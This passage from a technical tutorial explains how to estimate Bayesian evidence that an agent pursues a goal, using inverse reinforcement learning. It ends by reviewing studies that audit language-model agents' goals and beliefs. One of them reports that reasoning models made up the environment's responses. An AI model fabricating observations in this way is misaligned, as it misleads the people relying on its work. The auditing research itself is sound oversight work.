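If the list of goals is short, the observer can solve the MDP once for each reward, compute each likelihood, multiply it by the prior weight and sum the results. Under the Boltzmann rule with optimal Q-values, the same solutions work for every value of β. The tests by Chan and colleagues, with 64 rewards, and by Ghosal and colleagues, with 1,000, were small enough for exact sums.

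The sum needs logarithms. A thousand random choices among four options have probability 10⁻⁶⁰², far below the smallest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. If ℓᵢ is the log of the i-th likelihood times its prior weight and m is the largest ℓᵢ, then

log Z = m + log Σ exp(ℓᵢ − m),

where Z, from here on, stands for the evidence.

Enumerating every reward becomes impractical as goals become more complex. The 100-square grid has 100 rewards with a single goal square, but about 20 million (161,700 × 125) if three squares can each take one of five non-zero values.

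Before using another method on such a problem, the observer can test it on a case with a known answer. Suppose the only goal on the list is room A, and every p is equally likely. The likelihood of (8,1,1,0) is p⁸ × ((1 − p)/3)², and its average over p is exactly 1/4455. This is about 235 times the uniform model's evidence, a log ratio of 5.46 nats.

### Averaging over draws from the prior

The evidence is an average over the prior, so the simplest estimate draws N rewards from the prior and averages their likelihoods:

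Ẑ = (1/N) Σ P(D | Rᵢ).

*A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to the case of a person who answers two of ten questions correctly. With a flat prior on the success rate, the exact evidence is 1/11 = 0.0909, and twelve draws gave an estimate of 0.0945. The four-room example is also easy, and 1,000 draws of a room and a p give the first robot's evidence to within about 9%.

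The method fails when few draws fit the data. In the earlier example with 100 rooms, where the robot visited one room eight times, single-room rewards score 26.1 nats. If the observer draws 100 rooms at random, she misses the right one 37% of the time. The estimated score is then about −2, which makes a purposeful robot look aimless. The estimator is still correct on average, because runs that draw the right room more than once overestimate the score. With only ten draws, she misses the right room about 90% of the time.

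In importance sampling, the observer draws reward functions from a density g that resembles the posterior, so that most draws land where P(D | R)P(R) is large. The average of P(D | R)P(R)/g(R) over these draws estimates the evidence. Gronau and colleagues advise choosing a g with fatter tails than the posterior, because otherwise a few draws in the tails can dominate the average.

### Thermodynamic integration

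Another approach moves from the prior to the posterior in small steps. For a number t between 0 and 1, define a distribution proportional to P(D | R)ᵗ P(R), which is the prior at t = 0 and the posterior at t = 1. Let Z(t) be its normalising constant. The derivative of log Z(t) is the average log-likelihood under that distribution, so

log Z = ∫₀¹ E_t[log P(D | R)] dt.

This holds because Z(0) = 1. *Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics* (2018) points out that this requires a proper prior. The power t is not the rationality parameter β.

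The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a ladder of powers from 0 to 1.
2. Run an MCMC sampler such as PolicyWalk at each power, multiplying the log-likelihood by t in the acceptance ratio.
3. Average the log-likelihood over the draws at each power.
4. Add up the area under these averages with the trapezium rule.

For room A alone, the averages have an exact formula, so the table shows only the error from the trapezium rule. The correct score is 5.46.

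| Powers in the ladder | Estimated score in nats |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3.94 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 5.27 |
| 0, 1/16, 1/4, 9/16, 1 | 5.38 |

The average log-likelihood rises steeply near t = 0 and then levels off, so straight lines between the points run below the curve. Placing more of the powers near 0 reduces the error without extra computation. *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree* (2018) recommends this for the same reason. For the remaining bias, Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2012), in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, give a numerical correction that needs almost no extra computation.

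Stepping-stone sampling uses the same ladder but avoids the trapezium rule. For each pair of neighbouring powers, it estimates the ratio Z(t_k)/Z(t_(k−1)) by averaging P(D | R)^(t_k − t_(k−1)) over the samples drawn at t_(k−1), then multiplies the ratios to get the evidence. Both methods need a separate run at every power, and both fail if the sampler gets stuck on one group of rewards.

### Bridge sampling

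Bridge sampling combines draws from the posterior with draws from a simpler density g, such as a Gaussian fitted to the posterior draws. For almost any function h,

Z = E_g[h(R) P(D | R) P(R)] / E_post[h(R) g(R)],

where the numerator averages over draws from g and the denominator over draws from the posterior. The two integrals are identical except for a factor of Z. The best h is proportional to

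1 / (s₁ P(D | R) P(R) + s₂ Z g(R)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of draws from the posterior and from g. This formula contains Z, so the observer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until it settles. The choice of h also keeps every term in both averages bounded, so thin tails in g do less harm than in importance sampling.

Gronau and colleagues found bridge sampling accurate for a reinforcement-learning model of how people play a gambling task, both for one participant and for a group. The R package *bridgesampling* (2017) automates the method. For IRL, the main computational burden is solving the MDP separately for every draw from g.

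The method misses any part of the posterior that neither set of draws covers, and Ramachandran and Amir note that IRL posteriors typically have several peaks. Suppose a continuous reward model had four separate peaks, with the same weights as the four rooms had for the near-random robot at β = 1, where the largest was 0.366. If both the sampler and g covered only the largest peak, the estimate would omit 63% of the evidence, lowering the score by 1.0 nat.

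### Lower bounds and peak approximations

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer picks a convenient family of distributions q over rewards and adjusts q to maximise

E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity never exceeds log Z, and falls short of it by exactly the divergence of q from the posterior. If q were the posterior itself, the expression would be the earlier decomposition of the evidence.

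The gap depends on the robot. If p is averaged exactly and q puts all its weight on room A, the bound is 0.01 nats too low for the first robot, whose posterior gives A a probability of 0.989, and 1.3 nats too low for the near-random robot. A lower bound on the goal model's evidence can therefore support a claim that a goal explains the behaviour better than random choice does, but a low bound is weak evidence against a goal. Subtracting one model's lower bound from another's gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference in their log evidence.

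The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian around its peak, R̂:

log Z ≈ log [P(D | R̂) P(R̂)] + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det H,

where k is the number of parameters and H measures how sharply the log-posterior curves downwards at the peak. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies this to the rule of thumb used earlier for fitting β, the best log-likelihood minus (k/2) log n for n observations. For room A alone, where p is the only parameter, both give 5.51 nats, close to the exact 5.46.

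In most IRL models, some changes in the reward leave behaviour unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in those directions. If the Hessian H comes from the likelihood alone, its determinant is 0 and the Laplace estimate is infinite. Including the prior's curvature makes the estimate finite, but a Laplacian prior puts many of the best-fitting rewards exactly at zero, where the prior has a kink and its curvature is undefined.

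BIC errs in the opposite direction. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, point out that such criteria apply the same penalty to every parameter. On the 100-square grid with a reward for each state and action, 100 of the 400 parameters don't affect behaviour. With 1,000 observed choices, BIC still subtracts 3.45 nats for each of them, making the score 345 nats too low.

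### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean estimator needs only the posterior draws that PolicyWalk already produces. The average of 1/P(D | R) over the posterior is 1/Z, so the harmonic mean of the sampled likelihoods converges to the evidence. However, the observer should not use this estimator. *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) notes that statisticians immediately recognized that it could fail catastrophically, because its variance may be infinite.

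The variance is infinite even for room A alone. A tenth of the average comes from values of p below 0.1, which appear about once in 22 million posterior draws. A typical run of 1,000 draws contains no value of p below about 0.32, so it misses roughly a third of the average and overestimates the evidence by nearly half.

The estimator also barely changes with the width of the prior. In the earlier table, widening the uniform prior on β from 0–100 to 0–1,000 lowered the first robot's Bayes factor from 4.0 to 0.40. But large values of β fit the visits to B and C so badly that the two posteriors are practically identical, and the harmonic mean gives nearly the same estimate for both.

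A repaired version of the harmonic mean estimator averages φ(R)/[P(D | R)P(R)] over the posterior, where φ is a normalised density that lies well inside the posterior. In *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the Bayesian evidence with normalizing flows* (2024), a neural network learns φ. The repaired estimator uses the prior density, so it does respond to the prior's width. If φ extends beyond the posterior, the variance explodes again.

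### The Savage–Dickey shortcut

The comparison with random choice has a much simpler solution. At β = 0 the goal model is the uniform model, so P(D | β = 0) is the uniform model's evidence. Bayes' rule at that point gives

posterior density at 0 = prior density at 0 × P(D | β = 0)/P(D),

and therefore

Bayes factor for a goal = prior density at β = 0 / posterior density at β = 0.

This is the Savage–Dickey density ratio. *Savage-Dickey density ratio estimation with normalizing flows for Bayesian model comparison* (2025) notes that computing the ratio requires only the larger model's prior and posterior samples.

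The four-room example confirms it. The point β = 0 corresponds to p = 1/4, and the ratio is the same whether the observer works with β or with p. For room A alone, the flat prior on p has density 1 and the posterior is a Beta(9,3) distribution, whose density at 1/4 is

495 × (1/4)⁸ × (3/4)² = 0.00425.

The Bayes factor is 1/0.00425 = 235, as before. Room A has a prior weight of 1/4, so it contributes 58.8 to the full goal model's Bayes factor. The other three rooms add 0.6, for a total of about 59.

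The observer can apply the shortcut to all four rooms at once. The posterior density of p at 1/4, averaged over the rooms, is 0.0168, and 1/0.0168 is again 59. Each room contributes a quarter of this density, although B, C and D together have a posterior probability of only 1.1%, so a sampler that never left room A would give 235 instead.

The density at β = 0 is hard to estimate when the evidence is strong. According to *Detecting episodes of star formation using Bayesian model selection* (2020), the method needs enough posterior samples near the tested point. For room A alone, about one draw in 1,800 has p between 0.2 and 0.3. With the tally (80,10,10,0), the density at 1/4 is about 10⁻²⁸, and no realistic number of draws would include one near 1/4.

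If the prior allows only β ≥ 0, the tested point, β = 0, lies at the edge of the allowed range. A standard kernel estimate spreads each draw over a small neighbourhood, so near the edge it puts about half of the weight on impossible negative values. This halves the estimated density at β = 0 and raises the score by 0.7 nats.

The shortcut needs extra care when the rival model is a habit. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) states that the smaller model's prior on the remaining parameters must match the larger model's prior once the tested parameters take their special values. The uniform model meets this condition automatically, because the reward has no effect at β = 0. A goal in room A is a special case of the habit model, with the other three doors equally likely, but the priors on p differ. The habit model's flat prior over door probabilities,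 restricted to this case, has a density proportional to (1 − p)², whereas the goal model's prior is flat. Ignoring this difference gives a Bayes factor of 1.3 in favour of a goal in A over the habit, when the true factor is 5.8. *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox* (Marin and Robert, 2009) analyses such cases and compares a general correction with bridge sampling.

### Samplers for larger problems

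PolicyWalk becomes slow as the number of states grows, because it must keep finding new optimal policies. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going back takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Their sampler, ValueWalk, therefore proposes Q-values and computes the rewards from them. It also uses the slope of the posterior to guide long moves. The table gives the seconds needed for one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw.

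| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with slope-guided moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on three simulated control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a spacecraft. It returns only a posterior, and Bajgar and colleagues drop the evidence, P(D). But it computes the unnormalised posterior density that bridge sampling needs to estimate P(D).

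One of their simplifications would distort the evidence, even though they found that it did not noticeably change the samples. They left out the determinant that arises when a prior on rewards is converted into a prior on Q-values. If the agent's policy always ends up staying in the same state, wherever it starts, this determinant is 1 − γ. Omitting it at γ = 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 10, which adds 2.3 nats to the log evidence.

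*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) uses variational inference to avoid planning altogether. Its method, AVRIL, trains one neural network to output a distribution over rewards and another to output a single set of Q-values, with a penalty for inconsistency between the two. The paper applies AVRIL to intensive-care records to predict when doctors would ventilate patients or give antibiotics. Bajgar and colleagues report that AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks.

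AVRIL also returns only a posterior. Chan and van der Schaar start from the true lower bound on the evidence but replace the average over rewards with a single set of Q-values and add a penalty, so the objective is no longer a bound on the evidence.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes QVIRL, which learns a Gaussian distribution over Q-values instead of a single set of values. It also models how Q-values vary together, since adding a constant to all of them leaves behaviour unchanged. On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels.

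QVIRL's training objective can exceed the log evidence, although it resembles a lower bound. It takes the logarithm of each action's average probability, whereas the true bound averages the logarithms. For room A alone, if q is the exact posterior, an objective of this form is 0.38 nats above the log evidence. QVIRL's fitted distribution could still serve as g in importance sampling on a small MDP. Using AVRIL's fitted distribution would be riskier because AVRIL's distributions are too narrow.

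*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presents a sampler that infers both how many different rewards a group of demonstrators has and what those rewards are. On a 10 × 10 grid, it correctly sorted 20 trajectories into two types in 134 seconds. Splitting the work among eight processors made it 4.79 times faster, but its agreement with the true types fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This method also returns only a posterior, not the evidence.

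An observer can still get the evidence from a posterior-only method by rerunning it as the record grows, because P(D) is the product of the model's probabilities for each choice given the earlier ones. Suppose the first robot goes to A eight times, then to B, then to C. For room A alone, the eight visits to A have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 8/9 = 1/9, the visit to B has probability 1/30, and the visit to C has probability 2/33. The exact evidence is their product, 1/4455. This requires one posterior calculation per choice, or per batch of choices if the observer computes the joint probability of each batch.

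### Checking the number

The observer should use two estimators that rely on different information, so that a disagreement between them can expose a mistake. Thermodynamic integration needs only ratios of prior densities and assumes that the prior integrates to 1, while bridge sampling uses the prior density itself. If the code contains Ramachandran and Amir's misprinted Laplacian density, which is twice the correct value for each state, thermodynamic integration still gives the right answer, but bridge sampling overestimates the log evidence by 3.5 nats for five states.

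She should also repeat each estimate with several random seeds, starting from rewards that are far apart, because samplers can stay stuck on a wrong answer for a long time. In one of Katupilla and Lakshminath's tests, the sampler found three types of demonstrator after 300 rounds of updating, and in the main experiment it found the correct two after 500. The spread between seeds must be small compared with the difference in log evidence between the hypotheses. Ten rounds in the hallway favour single-room rewards over a habit by only 0.38 nats, so an error of half a nat could reverse the result.

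Finally, she should run the code on cases with known answers. With single-room rewards and a flat prior on p, it should give the first robot 4.1 nats and the near-random robot −1.1. With β fixed at 0, every score should be exactly 0. With an empty record, the evidence should be exactly 1, because every reward has a likelihood of 1 and the prior weights sum to 1. Bridge sampling will fail this last test if the prior is missing its normalizing constant.

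Simulation provides another check for small MDPs. Ramachandran and Amir compared their samples for a 16-state MDP with the generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory. The share of simulated agents that exactly reproduce a trajectory is an estimate of its evidence, including the probability of any random moves by the environment. In the hallway, about one simulated robot in 18,000 would make the same ten choices as the first robot, in the same order.

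## Testing and interpreting a score

Even a correctly computed score depends on the priors and rival models the observer chose. To test a score, the observer can vary those choices, run the same calculation on systems without goals, and check whether the inferred reward predicts what the agent does when its surroundings change.

### Reporting a range

For the first robot, suppose the observer accepts six versions of the goal model. Four use single-room rewards, each with a different prior: p uniform from 0 to 1, p uniform from 1/4 to 1, β exponential with mean 1, or β uniform from 0 to 10. The other two give every room its own reward, with shape α = 1 or 0.5. She also accepts two habit models, whose priors on the door probabilities have shape α = 1 or 0.5. The table shows the lowest and highest log Bayes factors in favour of a goal across these choices. The last column covers the twenty rounds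 in which the robot followed room A to its new door.

| Rival | Ten rounds, one layout | Twenty rounds, two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.7 to 4.4 | 9.9 to 10.7 |
| Habit about door positions, separate for each layout | −0.3 to 0.7 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Habit about signs that move with the rooms | −0.3 to 0.7 | −0.6 to 0.7 |

The comparison with random choice hardly depends on the priors. The comparison with a habit changes sign in the first column, so an observer who finds all of these priors reasonable cannot tell from ten rounds in one hallway whether the goal or the habit explains the behaviour better. After the rooms move, every combination of priors favours the goal over a habit about door positions. But none of this is evidence for the goal over the habit about signs, and reporting only the figure of 4.1 nats would have hidden that.

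The range depends on which priors the observer admits. A uniform prior on β from 0 to 1,000 would have lowered the first entry to −0.9, and she needs a reason to leave it out. She can look for one by simulating robots from the prior before she sees any scores. Under this prior, only about one robot in 250 makes any mistakes in ten rounds. An observer who expects ordinary robots to make occasional mistakes can reject the prior on that ground. If she rejects it only after seeing that it lowers the score, the range means little.

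### Agents without goals as controls

Scoring random agents shows how often chance alone produces a good score. In the hallway, we can calculate this exactly. With single-room rewards and a flat prior on p, 11% of robots that choose at random for ten rounds score above 0, 1.4% score above 1 nat, and about one in 600 scores as high as the first robot. An observer who tests 600 robots should expect to find about one like it even if none has a goal. In larger environments, she can estimate these rates by simulating random agents and running the whole procedure on each, including any fitting of β or a reward network.

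The observer also needs a control, which should be a reactive agent that behaves as regularly as the one she is studying. She can use the robot with the bent wheel, whose score shows how much of a purposeful robot's score comes from regularity alone. She should test it in every layout the studied agent meets, since the two robots behave differently only when the layout changes.

Running the test on an agent with a known goal shows how reliably it detects one. A robot that enters A with probability 0.8 makes eight or more visits in only 68% of ten-round records. If it makes seven, its score is about 2 nats, half the first robot's. A 2-nat difference between two short records is therefore weak evidence that the robots differ.

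### Predicting behaviour after a change

If the robot is pursuing room A, the reward inferred in one layout should predict its choices in another. The observer can take the posterior from the first ten rounds, average the likelihood of ten new choices over it, and compare the result with random choice. The same average would overestimate the evidence if computed on the first ten rounds, but it is a fair measure of prediction on the new ones. If the first robot moves to the reversed layout and again enters the rooms 8, 1, 1 and 0 times, the inferred reward predicts its new choices 6.3 nats better than random choice does. The prediction is 2.6 nats worse than random choice if the robot wanders and produces (3,3,2,2), and 4.4 nats worse if it keeps using the same doors.

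Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on simulated agents. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed every episode. Some agents were then trained on a different object. The researchers put each agent in new mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 and recording 100 episodes per pair. They used a Boltzmann choice rule to fit a score for each object on three quarters of the pairs, then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

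Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between two objects, so this result is evidence that a short list of rewards describes them. The mazes varied, so a habit of turning in a fixed direction cannot explain the result, but a reaction to an object's appearance, like the habit about coloured signs, still could.

The same experiments show why evidence for a goal in training does not reveal how the goal extends to new cases. An agent trained on red crosses may value redness, crosses or both. All three goals lead to the same behaviour while red crosses are the only objects around, and "red" is about as short as "cross", so a simplicity prior favours neither. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and that agents kept valuing features from the first stage of training after the second stage stopped rewarding them. An observer therefore needs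 to test an agent on choices where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

### Where the agent happens to go

MacDermott and colleagues warn that almost identical policies can get very different scores. This applies to a Bayes factor too, because it also depends only on the situations the agent reaches. Suppose two robots start at a charging dock between two hallways that lead to the same four rooms. In the left hallway both robots would enter room A eight times in ten, and in the right hallway both would choose almost at random. Their policies differ only at the dock, where one turns left and the other turns right. After ten rounds, the first robot has a room tally of (8,1,1,0) and a score of 4.1 nats, while the second has a tally of (3,3,2,2) and a score of −1.1 nats.

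To avoid this, the observer can start each robot in both hallways. Each robot then produces a combined tally of (11,4,3,2) and scores 1.5 nats. This score applies to an even mix of the two hallways and would change with a different mix, so a report should include the starting states along with the score.

A low score can also mean that the observer recorded the wrong variable. Suppose one of the four rooms, chosen at random each round, is lit, and a robot enters the lit room eight times in ten. Its tally by room could easily be (3,3,2,2), and an observer who considers only the rooms would give it a score of −1.1 nats. If she adds "the lit room" as a fifth goal and weights all five equally, the score rises to 3.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low value of their measure as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, because the system may have a goal that nobody thought to look for.

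### Planners and rewards

The tests so far vary priors, rivals and environments but keep the same rule connecting rewards to choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; conference publication 2018) ask what an observer can learn if she must also infer that rule. They call the rule a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They give the observer the best possible data, complete knowledge of the environment and of a deterministic policy π, and ask which pairs of planner and reward produce π.

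For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy, namely one that ignores its input and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Watching the agent in more environments can resolve other ambiguities in IRL, but not this one, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do everywhere.

A simplicity prior seems the obvious remedy, since a planner built to fit one policy looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and they name three degenerate pairs that produce π:

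- an indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

A prior of 2^(−length) cannot heavily penalize the three degenerate pairs, because each is within a constant of the length of the shortest pair that produces π. Any pair that produces π contains a description of π, since applying the planner to the reward yields it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. A few extra instructions turn that description into any of the three degenerate pairs.

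A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot determine the direction of a goal. If a planner p produces π when given the reward R, a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies p produces the same π when given −R. The reversal adds almost nothing to the description length, so skilfully pursuing something and perversely failing to avoid it are about equally simple explanations of π.

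The constant depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to write the true pair as a single symbol, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations that build the degenerate pairs are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones because it must record the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner for these people would have to reproduce such differences. The claim that the true pair is considerably longer is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and do not prove it.

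Penalising running time as well as length doesn't fix the simplicity prior. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can also run quickly if the planner can read the reward's program. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational or as a likely reward, and that she cannot learn these from behaviour.

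### What this does to the estimator

The estimator assumes a Boltzmann rule with β at least 0, which limits what the inferred goal means. The posterior of 0.989 for room A depends on the assumption that the robot favours rooms with higher rewards. If the observer gives half of the prior to mirror-image robots, with a negative β and a reward of −1 in the corresponding room, the probability that the robot wants A falls to 0.49, and the probability that it tries to avoid A and fails rises to the same value. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the evidence and the score of 4.1 nats against random choice stay the same, but the observer can't tell from the choices whether the robot wants A or is trying to avoid it.

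Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, deciding whether to call Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she calls because her cards make her the likely winner. If she wants Bob to win, she makes the same call because his confident play convinces her that he has the better hand. They suggest that an observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell which reward she has, if the observer knew what the variables in it stood for.

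The indifferent planner with an empty reward causes a different problem. Its policy is built in and the reward has no effect, so it is equivalent to the device rival. With an open-ended description language, this rival is never much longer than the shortest goal explanation, which caps the evidence for a goal, as the 500-bit interpreter did. Within that limit, the choice of language can determine the result.

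Suppose an agent on the 100-square grid always moves towards one corner, with a fixed rule for ties. Writing down its move in each square takes 200 bits, and naming its goal square takes 7. In a language with planning built in, the goal explanation is 193 bits shorter, a lead of 134 nats. In a language where the observer must first write a 500-bit planner, the goal explanation takes 507 bits, so the table of moves leads by 213 nats even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

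On a grid of 10,000 squares, the table needs 20,000 bits, while the goal explanation needs 514, including the planner. The goal explanation loses this advantage if the observer also counts the planner and goal together as a device. Observing more behaviour cannot settle whether something that plans can be a mere device, so the observer must decide.

### Is the score about the agent or the observer?

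Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this dependence applies to every part of the concept of an agent. They start from the view that a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. To check any of these conditions, an observer must make commitments that the system does not determine, and they call these commitments a reference frame. For example, we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, or a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Whether such a goal is meaningful depends on a standard that the observer chooses, and they call this choice arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

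Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion from the difficulties of measurement. Besides asking which cheese a single mouse wants, they consider two mice in one grid. If the mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do and what it expects. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. A measure that treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, as an MDP does, leaves out this interaction, and game-theoretic models that include it soon require too much computation to solve. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, but they are open to the view that existing measures are useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

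A defender of the estimator can accept most of this. A Bayes factor comes with a stated list of rewards, a choice rule, priors and rival hypotheses, so other observers can see these assumptions, change them and recompute. The table at the start of this section shows how much the result changes when they do. Some frames also deserve more weight than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by their power to predict or explain, and testing predictions on new layouts does this directly. Attributing a goal to the rock would not improve those predictions, just as attributing a desire to the lectern in Dennett's example does not help predict what it will do.

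This reply is stronger for goals and rivals than for the boundary of the system. Suppose the robot's control program issues steering commands at random, and the bent wheel takes the robot to room A whatever the command. An observer who counts the wheel as part of the robot records door choices and gets (8,1,1,0). One who draws the boundary around the program records four kinds of steering command and might get (3,3,2,2). Their scores are 4.1 and −1.1. A Bayes factor compares explanations of the same data, and these observers have different data, so they cannot use one to decide who drew the boundary correctly. They could agree to predict the same outcome, such as which room the robot ends up in, but that choice also favours one way of looking at the robot.

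The score is therefore objective only in a qualified sense. Observers who use the same inputs will agree on it, but it is a fact about the agent alone only to the extent that it stays stable when reasonable observers vary those inputs. For the first robot, the conclusion that its choices are not random is stable in this sense, but the conclusion that it has a goal rather than a habit is not.

### Language-model agents

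Three recent studies apply related ideas to language models, but none compares the evidence for a goal with the evidence for a goal-free alternative.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates goal-directedness from capability, which the estimator does not do. The goal is known, because the researchers state it in the prompt. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (full-capability performance − random performance).

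In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10%. A random pair averages 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 18 cm but it reaches 17.4 cm, it scores 0.8. The researchers estimate the 18 cm figure by testing the model on measurement alone, then simulating 10,000 towers built by an agent that uses that skill fully. Three other tasks involve splitting blocks into two towers of similar height, building those towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

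They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. A prompt urging the model to "really go for it" helped a little.

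These results show that performance and goal-directedness can diverge in language models. The tests included models trained to reason at length, but those often made up the environment's responses, so the findings may not carry over to current systems. The baseline is a random agent's performance in centimetres, not the probability of its actions. A fixed script that measures every block ten times and stacks the two tallest could score close to 1, and the measure provides no way to treat the script as a rival explanation.

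Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, come closest to the estimator's method, because they apply Bayesian IRL to a language model. They treat a prompt as a state and the model's completion as an action, so each episode has a single decision. Using a classifier that detects toxic text as the reward, they first train a model to write less toxic completions. They then pair each of its completions with one from the untrained model for the same prompt. The reward is a weighted sum θ·φ of numerical features φ of the text, with a Gaussian prior on the weights θ. The likelihood of a pair is

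σ(α θ·Δφ),

where Δφ is the difference between the two completions' features, α is a fixed temperature, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Variational inference gives an approximate posterior over θ.

Bou and colleagues use the posterior to measure the remaining ambiguity about the reward. They feed in the pairs in rounds and track the posterior's volume, taking steady shrinkage as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. They also flag prompts on which plausible rewards disagree. They then train the original model on the inferred reward and report toxicity reductions comparable to those from training on the true reward.

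The shrinking posterior is not evidence that the model has a goal. With this likelihood and a Gaussian prior, each new pair makes the log posterior more sharply curved, or at least no flatter, whichever completion came from the trained model. At its optimum, the variational fit's variances can therefore only shrink or stay the same as pairs are added, even if the pairs are pure noise. The successful retraining shows that the inferred reward is useful for reducing toxicity, not that the audited model was pursuing it.

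Comparing the reward model with a model that has no goal would take little extra work. At θ = 0 every pair has probability 1/2, so random labelling of 100 pairs has a log probability of −69.3 nats. The variational method already maximises a lower bound on the log evidence for the reward model. If that bound were −40, the reward model would fit the pairs at least 29.3 nats better than chance. But the likelihood only covers which of two completions the trained model wrote, not how probable it was to write that completion. Any consistent difference in style would therefore raise the score, so the observer would also need a reactive control, such as a model that only avoids a list of rude words.

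*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead looks inside the model, without assuming a particular reward. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small OpenAI model, to walk to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with the whole grid visible as text. The model's moves were less often optimal on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A model that relied on a fixed habit about directions should fail this kind of test.

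Keys also influenced the model's behaviour, even when they were useless. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. An estimator that included only the goal square as a possible reward would treat detours towards the key as random errors. Adding a small reward for keys would probably improve its predictions and raise the score.

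To find out what the model believed about the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that reads information from the model's internal activations. The probe recovered a blurred map, usually placing the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from mistaken beliefs. An observer could use such maps instead of assuming that the agent knows its environment. Without them, an estimator that dropped this assumption would have to infer both the agent's beliefs and its goal from the same choices.

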